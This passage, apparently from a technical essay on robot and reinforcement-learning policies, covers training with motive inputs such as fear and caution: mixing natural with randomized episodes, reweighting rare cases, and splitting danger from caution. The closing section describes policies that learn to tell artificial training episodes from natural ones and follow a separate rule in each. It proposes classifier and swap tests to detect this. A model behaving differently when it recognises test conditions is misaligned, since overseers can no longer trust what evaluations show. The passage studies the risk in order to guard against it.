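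Other motive variables can also provide evidence about the environment. A user may raise a robot's weight on stability because the floor is wet, and a policy trained on random weights will not learn to infer a wet floor from a high weight. Yoshida's agents inferred where food was from changes in their energy. Randomizing only the starting energy would preserve that information, since later changes would still reflect what the agent had eaten.

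### Mixing in natural data

One remedy is to mix natural episodes with episodes in which fear is drawn independently. If a fraction q of episodes are of the second kind, a frightened agent faces a predator with probability 0.5 − 0.4q. Fleeing is worthwhile when this probability exceeds 0.2, so the best policy still flees when afraid as long as q is below 75%. But the benefit of using fear shrinks well before that point, from 0.27 with natural data to 0.09 with an equal mix.

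The mix also weakens the incentive to read a drive. At the junction, if the lamp is always right in the natural half of the data and random in the other half, a policy that reads the drive earns 0.25 more reward than one that follows the lamp, instead of 0.5 more. An equal mix is therefore a workable compromise when an agent has both kinds of motive, though the incentive to read each kind is weaker than it could be.

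*Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (Wei, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used mixtures of simulated and real demonstrations to train a robot arm to push a T-shaped block into place. With 10 real demonstrations alone, the arm succeeded in 2 of 20 trials, and adding simulated ones raised this to 14. With 50 real demonstrations, adding simulated ones raised successes from 10 to 19. With 150, the arm succeeded in all 20 trials without simulated data, and adding it brought no gain. Mixing the data also worked better than training on simulated data first and real data afterwards. This agrees with the evidence that later training on natural data can undo decorrelation, although the two kinds of data here differed in physics and appearance, not in motives.

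### Reweighting

A designer can also keep only natural episodes and give the rare ones more weight. Suppose the lamp matches the motive in 950 of 1,000 recordings. Giving each of the 50 conflict cases a weight of 19 makes the two groups count equally. Random errors then matter more, because half the total weight rests on 50 recordings. A standard formula for the effective number of samples is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each recording. Here it gives 190, so the 1,000 weighted recordings provide roughly the precision of 190 equally weighted ones. Reweighting cannot help if the lamp always matches the motive, because there are no conflict cases to weight more heavily.

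For emotions, this method has an advantage over independent sampling because it can make fear independent of the scenery while keeping it a sign of danger. If the weights depend only on the observation and the motive, frightened episodes with the same observation get the same weight whether or not they contain a predator. The weights therefore can't change how often a predator is present for a given observation and motive.

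In reinforcement learning, a designer could save complete simulator states, including hidden predators, and restart more often from those with rare combinations of motive and observation. The correlation can return later in the episode, as it can with independent sampling.

*DDB* (2025) mentions a method for image classifiers that needs even fewer resources. It trains the network normally and then retrains only the last layer on balanced data. For a policy, this could work only if the earlier layers had kept the information about the motive. If the network had learned to discard its hunger input, the last layer would have no information about hunger to use.

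### Separating danger from caution

Fear usually combines two things, how likely danger is and how much the agent should mind it. A designer can provide them as separate inputs. The danger signal keeps its natural connection with predators. The other input, which we can call caution, sets the cost of capture in the reward, and the designer draws it at random. The best action then depends on both:

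| Cost of capture | Danger signal off (predator in 1.2% of cases) | Danger signal on (predator in 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stay | Stay |
| 5 | Stay | Flee |
| 100 | Flee | Flee |

A policy now needs the danger signal to estimate the risk and the caution level to decide whether the risk is worth taking. Raising the caution level makes the agent more timid without misleading it about the number of predators. The designer should check the two inputs separately. A swap test on caution can use any level, but a swap test on danger creates false alarms, so it shows whether the policy responds to the signal but not how well the policy performs.

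Shan and colleagues built a similar division into their simulated vehicles, separating radio signals from battery and time. They wanted faster and safer navigation and did not sample either part independently, so their design is a precedent for the split but does not test it.

Even with the split, the policy can still ignore a danger signal that it could compute from its own observation. That is fine for performance, but if a designer wants the displayed fear to explain the robot's behavior, caution is the more dependable control, because the policy can't infer it from the scene.

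### Recognizing the artificial cases

A policy trained on a mixture of natural and artificial data can also learn a separate rule for each if the two look different. At the junction, suppose the lamp is always correct in the natural episodes and random in the artificial ones, which have slightly different lighting. A policy can use the lighting to tell them apart and earn full reward by following the lamp in natural episodes and its motive in artificial ones. It then has no incentive to read its motive in the natural episodes, where the designers most want it to.

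In experiments, robot policies distinguish between kinds of training data, at least when that is useful. Wei and colleagues examined the internal signals of their block-pushing policies and found that the successful ones distinguished simulated scenes from real ones. Making the simulated images match the real ones perfectly worsened performance, and giving the policy an explicit label for the environment improved it. The simulated and real environments had different physics, so they required different actions.

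*A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same on more varied tasks. Policies did best when they represented simulated and real scenes similarly enough to share skills but distinctly enough to adjust their actions. In a small artificial example, the alignment of the representations explained about 50% of the variation in error, while the proportions of the data mixture explained only about 20%. Adding more artificial cases may therefore do little if the policy recognizes them as artificial.

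Neither study gave the policy a motive variable, and no experiment here shows a policy using its motive only in decorrelated episodes. The designer can guard against this possibility fairly easily by generating both kinds of episode in the same simulator, with the same lighting and starting positions, and training a classifier to tell them apart from the observation alone. If the classifier succeeds, the policy might also be able to distinguish them. The swap test should then use scenes from the natural episodes, where a policy with a separate rule for each kind of episode would fail.
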